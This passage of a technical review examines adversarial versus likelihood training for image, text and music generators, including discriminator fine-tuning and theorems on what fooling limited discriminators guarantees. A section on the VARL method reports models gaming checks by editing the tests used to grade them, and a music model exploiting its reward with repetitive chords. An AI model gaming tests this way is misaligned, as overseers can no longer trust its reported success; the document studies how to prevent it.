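A loss of 15,300 bits sounds as if the generator had missed nearly everything about the data. It might instead have missed something nobody can see. Suppose real images vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and generated images with a standard deviation of s. If both are Gaussian, that direction contributes

KL(p||q) = ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2 nats.

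At s = 0.1 this is 47 nats, or 68 bits. About 225 such directions out of 3,072 would produce the entire CIFAR-10 gap.

Real images have many directions in which they hardly vary. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring pixels differ mainly by the uniform noise that the researchers added, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 of an intensity level. If a generator omits this noise, its images look no worse, and their Wasserstein distance from the data barely changes, because adding the noise back would move each pixel by less than one level. An unrestricted discriminator could tell the generated images from the real ones almost perfectly, but a convolutional critic with clipped weights may not.

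Danihelka and colleagues found good evidence that something like this happened. The matrix of derivatives of the WGAN generator had low rank, so small changes in its input moved the image in only a few directions. The generator's own samples averaged −1.12 bits per dimension. A generator that matched the noisy images would average at least zero, because its outputs would include noise one level wide in every pixel. All 19,867 validation images had a poor likelihood, whereas a generator that only left out some kinds of face would have given a poor likelihood just to those faces.

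The kernel density estimates support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, placing Gaussians around a few thousand of the adversarial model's samples gave real images a loss of 8.28 bits per dimension, compared with the model's exact loss of 8.53. Crude smoothing alone thus recovered 0.25 bits per dimension, or nearly 800 bits per image. *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows* (2023) suggests why the surface becomes thin. Deriving GAN training from likelihood adds a term that rewards the generator's entropy, which the WGAN objective lacks.

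Thinness is probably not the whole explanation, though. In 2016, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues estimated GAN likelihoods by assuming that the outputs carry Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this assumption would hide a thin surface, yet Grover and colleagues report that those GANs still had much poorer likelihoods than models trained for likelihood. The 2017 experiments do not show how much of the 15,300 bits comes from invisible noise and how much from missing content.

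### Were the 2017 models too weak?

A weak network can't explain the likelihood gap. The same architecture reached 3.54 bits per dimension when Grover and colleagues trained it for likelihood, so it could represent a far better density than adversarial training found. Later gains in likelihood have also been small compared with the 5-bit gap. On 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) lists 3.81 bits per dimension for a 2018 flow, 3.69 for a 2019 flow and 3.31 for a more recent flow-matching model. Better likelihood training would widen the gap unless adversarial training also improved.

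The poor samples from likelihood training, which had an Inception score of 2.92, were at least partly due to the small flows used in 2017. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive image quality on ImageNet at up to 256 × 256 pixels from a flow trained only to maximize likelihood. However, *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern flows need Gaussian noise in their training images to train stably, and then remove the noise from their samples in a separate step. The exact likelihood applies only to the noisy images.

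### Fine-tuning with a discriminator since 2025

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps, or autoregressive models, which predict an image as a sequence of tokens. Training for both begins with likelihood or a closely related objective. Diffusion models are trained to reduce denoising error, which, suitably weighted, gives an upper bound on log loss. Researchers usually judge the results by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Unlike the Inception score, FID uses real images as well as generated ones, comparing the mean and covariance of a classifier's features on the two sets. A lower FID is better.

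The diffusion model with the best FID is often not the one with the best likelihood. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) gets strong results on both measures by using a model trained for image quality in the early denoising steps and one trained for likelihood in the later steps. This fits the thin-surface account, since the last steps determine the finest detail. High likelihood is also a poor guide to which individual images look good. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), the generated images with the highest likelihood were mostly simple ones with clean backgrounds, and selecting them gave a slightly worse FID than selecting at random.

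Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, come closest to a modern version of the 2017 experiments. They start from a pretrained model, keep a frozen copy q0, and build the discriminator out of the two:

D(x) = σ(β log(q(x)/q0(x))),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training this discriminator to separate real images from the frozen copy's samples also trains q, with no second network. With a suitable weight on the generated samples, the optimum is the one derived in the previous section, so q overshoots p when β is below 1.

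Zheng and colleagues typically used β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the three-outcome example, the optimum at β = 0.1 has a KL of 2.97 nats, compared with 0.20 for the uniform starting model. Their training never gets near the optimum. Each round lasts less than 1 per cent of the pretraining time, and they keep the checkpoint with the best FID as the next frozen copy. The likelihood also need not fall at first. At the start of a round, the average gradient of the term for generated samples is zero because probabilities add up to one, so the first step points in the same direction as likelihood training.

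For diffusion models, FID fell from 1.97 to 1.38 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.60 to 0.97 on 64 × 64 ImageNet. For VAR-d30, a large autoregressive model, it fell from 4.74 to 1.79. More training on the original diffusion loss brought no improvement. Zheng and colleagues report FID and Inception scores but no likelihood on held-out images. They prove a bound on KL(p||q), but only for the unmodified loss with β = 1 and only if the ratios between the distributions are bounded.

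In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a separate discriminator and keep the diffusion loss, much like the hybrid objective of 2017. For one model, FID improved from 33.27 to 28.59. Recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, rose from 0.361 to 0.406, so there was no sign of mode dropping. The average similarity between generated images and their nearest training images stayed at 0.586, which is evidence against memorisation. The original model had produced too little fine detail, and the discriminator corrected most of the shortfall, whereas adversarial training had reduced fine variation in the 2017 flows. The added detail may also have improved the likelihood, but Lin and colleagues do not list likelihood among their metrics.

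The method did not work on latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a frozen decoder turns into pixels. In one variant, recall fell from 0.433 to 0.188. *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026) reports better results with such models, reaching an FID of 9.42 after 1.2 million steps, against 13.79 after 2 million for ordinary training. In the same comparison, however, training with an earlier adversarial method diverged.

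*Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method that drops the likelihood term altogether. It fine-tunes image models that predict discrete tokens, using only a Fréchet distance computed from fixed, pretrained networks. FID fell by 41 per cent on average over eight models, and recall rose in six. Such gains can be narrow, however. In one test, training only on the features used to compute FID improved FID from 5.30 to 3.06, but an average over six feature networks worsened slightly, from 16.76 to 16.97. This paper also reports no likelihood.

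The computation required is a partial excuse for not measuring a diffusion model's likelihood. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single likelihood requires hundreds to thousands of network evaluations, and offers a method that cuts this by a factor of about a hundred. The excuse doesn't apply to autoregressive models such as VAR, which both Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. Such a model gives the exact log loss on an image's tokens in one forward pass, so measuring it on held-out images before and after fine-tuning would have taken very little computation.

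## What happens when language models are trained against a discriminator?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built many GANs for text. Most hoped to fix exposure bias, which arises because a likelihood-trained language model learns to predict the next word of human text but, when it generates, has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. The main obstacle was that text is discrete. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel slightly, but a language model chooses whole tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly. SeqGAN, published in 2017, got around this by using reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward for a finished sentence, to make high-scoring sentences more probable. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) then showed that, on news text, ordinary likelihood training gave a better combination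 of quality and diversity than the GANs tested.

Earlier comparisons used samples from likelihood-trained models at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its most likely next tokens, which gives better but more uniform sentences. In one standard test, a small fixed network generated the "real" text, and its log loss on a generated sentence measured that sentence's quality, with lower scores being better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a later design, LeakGAN, scored 7.04, while the likelihood-trained model scored 9.40. But at a temperature of 0.4, the likelihood-trained model scored 5.50. Near zero it scored 4.58, but it repeated a single sentence. Caccia and colleagues therefore varied the temperature and plotted quality against diversity. Likelihood training beat their own GAN along the whole curve, even though the GAN had six times as many tuning trials.

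Unlike the image GANs of the previous section, SeqGAN gives a probability for every possible next token, so its log loss is easy to compute. Caccia and colleagues found that the held-out loss jumped as soon as adversarial training began, while the entropy of the output dropped. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured SeqGAN's loss on Wikipedia text at 1.85 bits per character after likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training. This increase makes a typical 100-character passage about 16,000 times less probable. The best language models of the time scored 1.19. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) searched over training settings and found that adversarial learning consistently made results worse. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap between adversarial and likelihood training, and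 slightly beat likelihood training on one combined measure of quality and diversity, but the likelihood-trained model's samples appeared more diverse on another measure.

### From text GANs to imitation learning

The current methods descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016. GAIL trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, from recordings of an expert. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent is trained by reinforcement learning to take actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator's output serves as the reward, so nobody has to write one by hand. For a language model, the prompt is the situation the agent faces and the response is its action.

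In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, against a discriminator. The discriminator, which also started from a pretrained model, compared a human response with a generated response to the same prompt. Human raters preferred TextGAIL to a GPT-2 fine-tuned by likelihood, by 59.6 to 34.6 per cent for sentences built from given words and by 60.5 to 23.4 per cent for story endings. There was no significant difference for image captions and news, which the models wrote without a prompt.

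Wu and colleagues stopped training TextGAIL when its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, matched that of the likelihood-trained model. The two models therefore had about the same log loss, but readers still noticed differences between them. TextGAIL reached that log loss partly by training on human responses. At the start, these made up 30 per cent of its training examples and received a fixed high reward, which works much like likelihood training. Without them, training diverged and perplexity was 133 instead of 15. Training also diverged without PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

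### Human demonstrations as a check on a verifier

Since 2025, several groups have returned to adversarial training with much stronger pretrained models, often combining the discriminator's score with another reward. *Right in the Right Way* (July 2026) combines it with a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an output succeeds. Its method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's score of 0 or 1 by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. Wrong answers therefore get no reward, while the reward for a right answer increases with its resemblance to the demonstrations.

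At each training step, the language model writes eight outputs for every prompt. The verifier checks them, and the discriminator scores those that pass. Training then raises the probability of outputs whose reward is above the average for their prompt. The discriminator starts as a copy of the language model and learns from demonstrations and from generated outputs that passed the verifier. Including failed outputs would teach it to detect wrong answers, which the verifier already does.

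The first experiment used 22,000 human corrections of faulty Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping its edits about as small as people's. Training on the verifier alone produced similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch even though it was told not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

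The second experiment used 25,000 stories from Reddit. The verifier was a language model that judged whether a generated story was better than the human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, according to a different, stronger judge. Training on the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. A discriminator that checked only whether a story was ominous would have an advantage of more than 0.4 against that model. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution.

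The third experiment tested reward hacking directly. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the file of tests used to check it, so it could cheat by editing the tests. The 15,000 training examples had demonstrations from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which cheated in a tenth of them. Training on the verifier alone produced cheating rates above 96 per cent. With VARL the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as high as with a verifier that the model could not alter. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then fell. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of generated output.

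This is good evidence that a discriminator can keep a model from exploiting another, faulty reward, but the protection depends on the demonstrations. If most of them had contained cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded it.

### Restoring variety in musical accompaniment

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* applies the same idea to a small model that plays chords to a live melody without access to upcoming notes. The model was first trained by likelihood on about 23,000 pairs of melodies and chord sequences, then by reinforcement learning with a coherence reward from networks trained to recognise whether a melody and its chords belong together. It learned to exploit this reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

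The GAPT method adds a discriminator that learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in the data. The table compares GAPT with likelihood training and with the same reinforcement learning without a discriminator. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns.

| Chords | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
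|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords in the data | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test set, training against the discriminator restored about two thirds of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed, with no loss of harmony. On the unseen collection, GAPT's diversity was close to that of the original chords, while the likelihood-trained model varied its chords more than the composers did. Twelve musicians also played with GAPT and with an earlier system trained without a discriminator, which one of them said "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The musicians rated GAPT significantly higher for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt.

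GAPT's discriminator was not enough by itself to prevent malformed output. GAPT also has rule-based penalties for invalid output, silence, early stopping and repetition. When the researchers removed all four, the model produced malformed sequences that still received the remaining rewards. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output largely solved the problem. A likely reason is that GAPT adds its rewards together, and its adversarial reward, −log(1 − D), never falls below zero. An obviously generated sequence therefore gets little adversarial reward but keeps its coherence reward. VARL multiplies its rewards, so the same sequence would receive almost nothing. When VARL's researchers added the rewards instead in the experiment with editable tests, the method worked less well because cheating outputs still received some reward.

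### Rewards for individual steps of reasoning

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) try to learn a reward for reasoning using only worked solutions and no verifier. Their discriminator can score every token of a solution. The reward is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive where the discriminator classifies the reasoning as good (D > 1/2).

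A plain discriminator might only learn to recognise the expert's style. To prevent this, Fanconi and colleagues count a generated solution as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. They also insert errors into expert solutions and count those as negative examples. This makes the discriminator's score closer to an estimate of correctness than to a test of where the text came from. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human solutions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 31 per cent accuracy with a discriminator that separated expert from model, and 56 per cent once matching answers counted as positive.

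With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method reached 85.8 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 70.1 per cent for likelihood training on the same solutions and 89.0 per cent for reinforcement learning with a verifier. Across three models and three data sets, the best variant beat likelihood training in seven of nine cases. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The gains on medical and general science questions were below 3 percentage points.

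Depending on the variant, the discriminator scores only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. Scoring only the last token usually worked best. Scoring every token brought the 7-billion-parameter model down to 38.4 per cent on GSM8K. In all three variants, training averages the scores over a solution and gives every token the same credit, so denser scores add noise without helping the model learn which step to change. Denser scores are more useful for locating errors. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in the score came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent by chance.

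In some of their runs, the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, while the language model's accuracy on the held-out questions did not improve. This happened more often with denser scores.

### Keeping the discriminator useful

As in the first GANs, a discriminator that rejects every output with near certainty gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. VARL therefore updates its discriminator only when the discriminator's accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80 per cent. GAPT updates its discriminator at fixed intervals for the first 200 steps, and after that only when the average adversarial reward exceeds 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. GAPT updated its discriminator only 67 times in 1,000 rounds of training. These rules keep training stable, but they mean that neither method requires outputs to be indistinguishable from the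 data. VARL's discriminator can stop learning at 80 per cent accuracy, which is an advantage of 0.6.

The opposite danger is that the discriminator lags behind and the generator can exploit its errors. Fanconi and colleagues guard against this by updating the discriminator three times for every update of the language model. They also clip the reward for each token to a fixed range, which limits how much the model can gain from a single very wrong score. Clipping made little difference. Accuracy varied between 52 and 58 per cent over six settings, and the run without clipping was among the best.

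VARL's score lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping. But a bounded score penalises a model only slightly for leaving out rare cases. With an ideal discriminator and outputs that all pass the verifier, a model that matches the demonstrations has an average score of 0.5. If it leaves out 1 per cent of them entirely, its average falls only to 0.4975.

Replay buffers store older generated samples to keep the discriminator from forgetting old faults, the problem described earlier. Fanconi and colleagues keep the 50 most recent batches. VARL draws half of its generated examples from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all outputs that have passed the verifier since training began. The older half may explain why cheating fell as low as 1 per cent when 10 per cent of the demonstrations cheated. An ideal discriminator trained only on current outputs would begin to favour cheating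 once it was rarer in those outputs than in the demonstrations. VARL's buffer still held the cheating outputs from around step 30, so cheating could remain a sign of generated text.

A discriminator can also rely on superficial differences. When VARL's discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Training became steadier when the researchers gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, characters and style instead. GAPT's discriminator sees the chords but not the melody. When it was shown both, diversity on the test set fell from 26.6 to 23.5, which the researchers attribute to the discriminator memorising training pairs. They also soften the discriminator's training labels to reduce overfitting.

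Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give the discriminator only eight numbers per response, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. That model won 79.0 per cent of comparisons against the original Qwen. Training against the discriminator raised this to 85.8 per cent, while training to maximise the two ratings directly lowered it to 73.8 per cent. The discriminator rewards ratings that are typical of the demonstrations, which is safer than rewarding the highest ratings possible. Wiliński and colleagues nevertheless warn that using a small set of features does not prevent over-optimisation. Training also does not reward the generator for matching anything the features leave out.

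KL penalties limit the damage from any error in the score. GAPT uses a small one, which did not prevent the loss of diversity without the discriminator. VARL uses one only for stories, because training was unstable without it. In VARL's test of a KL penalty as a replacement for the discriminator, cheating stayed above 96 per cent with coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01.

That test does not show that a stronger penalty would fail. Suppose the starting model cheats 1 per cent of the time. A model that always cheats, but keeps the relative probabilities of the cheating outputs the same, has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the starting model. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while successful cheating earns a reward of 1. A much larger coefficient might have reduced cheating, but it would also have limited useful learning. In the story experiment, raising the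 coefficient already limited the improvement in win rate.

### Diversity and likelihood after tuning

For both VARL and GAPT, measured diversity was higher with the discriminator than without it. Fanconi and colleagues judge their models by accuracy and do not report diversity. The VARL measurement is fairly coarse. The researchers had a language model label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre and pacing, and compared the label frequencies one feature at a time. A model could match all of these frequencies and still combine the features in unusual ways. A kind of story that makes up one in a thousand would probably not appear in the sample, so its disappearance would go unnoticed.

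None of the three papers reports the tuned model's log loss on held-out demonstrations. This would have been easy to measure for VARL's stories, because the model writes them without reasoning first. It is harder to measure for bug fixing, where the model reasons before it writes a correction. The human demonstrations contain only the correction, so computing its probability requires summing over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

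The older results for SeqGAN suggest that the log loss would rise, although those models were far weaker and, unlike TextGAIL, had no human examples mixed into their adversarial training. As with training on human preferences, a rise would not be a failure in itself. Comparing VARL with training on the verifier alone would be more useful. It would show how much of the likelihood lost to the verifier's reward is recovered by adding the discriminator, and whether the recovery extends to rare kinds of story that the 15 features miss.

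## What does fooling a limited set of discriminators guarantee?

Any limited class of discriminators can miss real differences, as VARL's comparison of stories could because it checked features one at a time. Let F be the class, let each function f in it give every example a number from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest advantage that any of them has. Then

|E_p f − E_q f| ≤ ε for every f in F.

Fooling a limited set of discriminators guarantees only that each function's average over generated examples is within ε of its average over real ones. Any stronger conclusion requires an assumption about p or q.

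The inequality extends to weighted sums. If g = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ, subtracting one average of g from the other cancels the constant w₀, so the two averages differ by at most (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) ε.

Suppose the discriminators can use only word frequencies, with one function for each word that gives its share of the words in a document. A generator that matches the average of every function also matches the average word length, which is a weighted sum of those averages, but it need not match anything about word order. For example, suppose a source writes "dogs bark" half the time and "cats purr" the other half. A generator that writes "bark dogs" and "purr cats" equally often gives every discriminator in the class an advantage of zero, but it never produces a real document, so its KL is infinite. Another generator, which draws two words independently from the four, also fools the whole class.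 It gives each real document a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/2, so its KL is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A discriminator outside the class that checked for the two real sentences would be right 94 per cent of the time.

Even the word frequencies match only on average. If half the real documents are about football and "goal" makes up 2 per cent of their words, while the rest never use it, a generator can match the average by making "goal" 1 per cent of the words in every document.

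A richer class of discriminators gives a stronger guarantee, but one that can still be weak when the advantage is not exactly zero. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) prove that if every single-neuron network has an advantage of exactly zero, then q = p, because weighted sums of neurons can approximate any continuous function. In practice, the advantage is never exactly zero, and approximating a complicated function may take enormous weights. For single rectified linear neurons and examples with d coordinates, they bound the difference between p and q in the average of any bounded 1-Lipschitz function by ε to the power 2/(d + 3), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small colour image, d is 3,072, so halving the bound requires dividing ε by about 10⁴⁶³.

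### Replaying stored examples

To see how different from p a generator can be while fooling a very large class of discriminators, consider one that stores m real examples, drawn independently from p, and outputs one of them at random each time.

Take a single discriminator f. Its average over the generator's outputs is the mean of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value E_p f. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such a mean is off by more than ε:

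probability ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

If the class has |F| members, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 2|F| exp(−2mε²). This step is the union bound. The sum is at most δ once

m ≥ ln(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the stored examples fool every discriminator in the class at once.

Because the number of stored examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators, the result covers very large sets of discriminators. Programs of a million bits can describe at most 2^1,000,000 discriminators, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 693,000. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 139 million stored examples suffice. No million-bit discriminator can then identify the source of a single example with more than 52.5 per cent accuracy, however long it runs and even if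 somebody designs it after seeing the stored examples. A discriminator with a complete list of the stored examples could easily exceed that accuracy, but a million bits is less than a hundredth of a bit per example, which is too little to hold the list.

This generator gives probability zero to everything it has not stored. If the data are paragraphs or photographs, that includes almost every new example, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is close to 1.

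Doubling the length of the discriminators doubles m, and halving ε quadruples it. The confidence level has little effect on m, since cutting δ from 0.01 to one in a billion adds only about 3,200 examples.

The result is less worrying for large discriminators. For a billion parameters of 16 bits each, m is about 2.2 trillion, far more examples than a developer is likely to have. The formula gives a number of stored examples that is enough to fool the discriminator. Fewer may also be enough, but the formula doesn't show that replaying an ordinary training set would fool a discriminator of that size.

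The guarantee also applies only to discriminators that judge one output at a time. A sample of about 14,000 outputs from the generator with 139 million stored examples has an even chance of containing an exact repeat, which would practically never happen with real paragraphs.

### The theorem for neural networks

A neural network's weights can vary continuously, so a class of networks is infinite and the union bound does not apply directly. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, get around this by rounding. If a small change in the weights changes the output only slightly, a fine grid of weight settings represents the whole class closely enough. The number of grid points is exponential in the number of parameters N, so its logarithm is roughly proportional to N. They prove that a random sample of m examples from p fools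 every network in the class to within ε if

m ≥ c N Δ² log(L L_φ N/ε) / ε².

Here c is an unspecified constant, L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its weights, and Δ and L_φ limit the size and slope of the function that the training objective applies to that output. The chance of failure is at most e^(−N). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a generator needs only about N/ε² distinct outputs to fool all discriminators with N parameters. The theorem covers Wasserstein training and the original GAN objective, provided the logarithm in the latter is capped so that it can't go to minus infinity.

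Adding more real training examples, however many, does not solve this problem, because the discriminator still has only N parameters with which to distinguish them from the generator's outputs.

The same theorem also implies that an advantage measured on samples is close to the true one, because a moderate sample is enough to estimate the average of every discriminator in the class. More powerful classes lack this property. Arora and colleagues compare a high-dimensional Gaussian with a sample from itself, of any size polynomial in the dimension. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. Two samples from the same Gaussian therefore look far apart by either measure, even though the true distance is zero. Keeping the class small makes the measured advantage reliable, but it also lets a generator fool the class with a few stored examples.

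They also offer an explanation of why generators so often fool their discriminators. If networks with N parameters can each be set to output a single chosen example, a network with roughly N² parameters can combine enough of them to fool every N-parameter discriminator. This argument requires no assumption about the data, so a generator's success is weak evidence that it has captured any of the data's structure.

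One attempted remedy was to have the discriminator judge pairs of images and noise vectors. BiGAN and ALI, two designs from 2016, do this by adding an encoder that maps each image back to a vector. The designers hoped that the generator would have to learn the whole distribution for the pairs to match. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) shows that it need not. The proof assumes that a small, scattered share of each image's pixels is pure Gaussian noise, which a viewer would not notice. The encoder outputs those pixels as the vector. The generator divides the possible vectors into equally probable blocks and stores one image for each. This encoder and generator can bring the training objective close to its best value, and the number of stored images they need grows more slowly than the square of the discriminator's size.

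### Counting a generator's distinct images

These theorems show that poor solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether it does by looking for repeated images in batches of a generator's output. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half. More generally, if a generator chooses uniformly among K images, the chance of a repeat in a batch of s is about 1 − exp(−s²/2K), which reaches one half when s is about 1.2√K.

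An image GAN practically never produces the same pixels twice, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checked whether any pair looked like the same image. If a batch of s images had an even chance of containing a duplicate, Arora and Zhang took s² as a rough upper estimate of the number of distinct images the GAN could produce.

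They tested three GANs trained on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Two of these were DCGAN, a standard convolutional design, and MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three such networks. They also tested a Stacked GAN, the best model of CIFAR-10 at the time, on each of the dataset's ten classes separately. Each class has 6,000 images.

| Generator and images | Batch size for an even chance of a duplicate | Estimated distinct images |
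|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, automobiles and frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, cats and trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so the generators were not copying the training set. This agrees with the theorem, in which the stored examples can be any sample from p. A search for copied training images would therefore not have revealed the problem.

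Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. Given the theorem, we would expect this pattern if training exploits the loophole. However, Arora and Zhang describe the experiment as crude, and the pattern may instead arise because a larger discriminator gives the generator better gradients.

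The test has other limits. A generator that produces one image 10 per cent of the time and never repeats any other has a 61 per cent chance of producing a duplicate in a batch of 20, even if it can produce an enormous number of distinct images. Repeating one image that often is still a fault, but a different one from producing too few distinct images. On photographs of bedrooms, the most similar pairs shared a corrupted noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 images. Arora and Zhang also tested variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator trained by approximately maximising likelihood, but the faces were too blurry to tell whether any two were the same. The experiments therefore don't show that likelihood training would have produced more variety.

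More recent measurements suggest that the problem is not specific to adversarial training. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) match each generated image to the most similar training image and count how many different training images are matched. If a model imitated every training image equally often and generated as many images as the training set contains, it would match 63 per cent of the training images. From the actual count, they estimate what share the model would match if it kept generating images indefinitely, correcting for the fact that real images also match unevenly. None of the leading image models they tested, mostly diffusion models, exceeded 77 per cent. The estimate assumes that the model imitates the images it can match equally often, so a model that can match every training image but strongly favours some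 would also score below 100 per cent. These models did not train against a discriminator, so low diversity alone does not show that a generator has exploited a weak one.

### When a small advantage does limit KL

Under some conditions, fooling a limited class is as good as a guarantee about likelihood. Write r for the log ratio log(p/q), and add the KL divergences in both directions:

KL(p||q) + KL(q||p) = E_p log(p/q) + E_q log(q/p) = E_p r − E_q r.

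The sum of the two divergences is exactly the difference between the averages of one function, r. Suppose r is a weighted sum of discriminators in the class, r = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ. The rule for weighted sums then gives

KL(p||q) + KL(q||p) ≤ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) ε.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove this bound and a version for ratios that the class can only approximate. In that version, the bound grows by 2e if some weighted sum is within e of r everywhere.

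The bound can be checked on the three-outcome source, using a class with one function for each outcome, equal to 1 on that outcome and 0 elsewhere. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the uniform generator, r is 0.588 on A, −0.105 on B and −1.204 on C. Taking −0.105 as the constant leaves weights of 0.693 for A and −1.099 for C, whose absolute values add up to 1.792. The largest advantage in the class is 0.267, from the function for A. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 0.478 nats, compared with 0.441 nats for the actual sum of the two divergences.

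Another generator emits A 65 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C once in a million. The largest advantage falls to 0.1, but the total weight rises to 11.7 because r is 11.5 on C. The bound is 1.167 nats, and the true sum is 1.163. As q(C) approaches zero, the advantage barely changes while the weight grows without limit. How much a small advantage guarantees therefore depends on the size of the weights, which cannot be determined from the discriminator's score.

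For the generator that replays stored examples, r is infinite on almost all real data, so the bound gives no information. For word frequencies, the bound is useful only in unusual cases, such as when both the data and the generator draw the words of a fixed-length document independently. Then r is a weighted sum of the document's word frequencies, and matching those is enough. In ordinary text, r also depends on word order, which no weighted sum of word frequencies can express.

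The bound also helps explain why log loss rose in the flow models that Grover and Danihelka trained, even as the models got better at fooling the critic. In the earlier example of a thin direction, real images vary with a standard deviation of 1 and generated images with a standard deviation of s, so r equals x²/(2s²) − x²/2 plus a constant. The weight on x² is therefore 49.5 at s = 0.1 and about 5,000 at s = 0.01. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms. Images concentrate near thin surfaces, which makes the weights huge or the log ratio undefined, so a falling GAN loss puts no useful limit on KL.

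### Discriminators matched to a generator family

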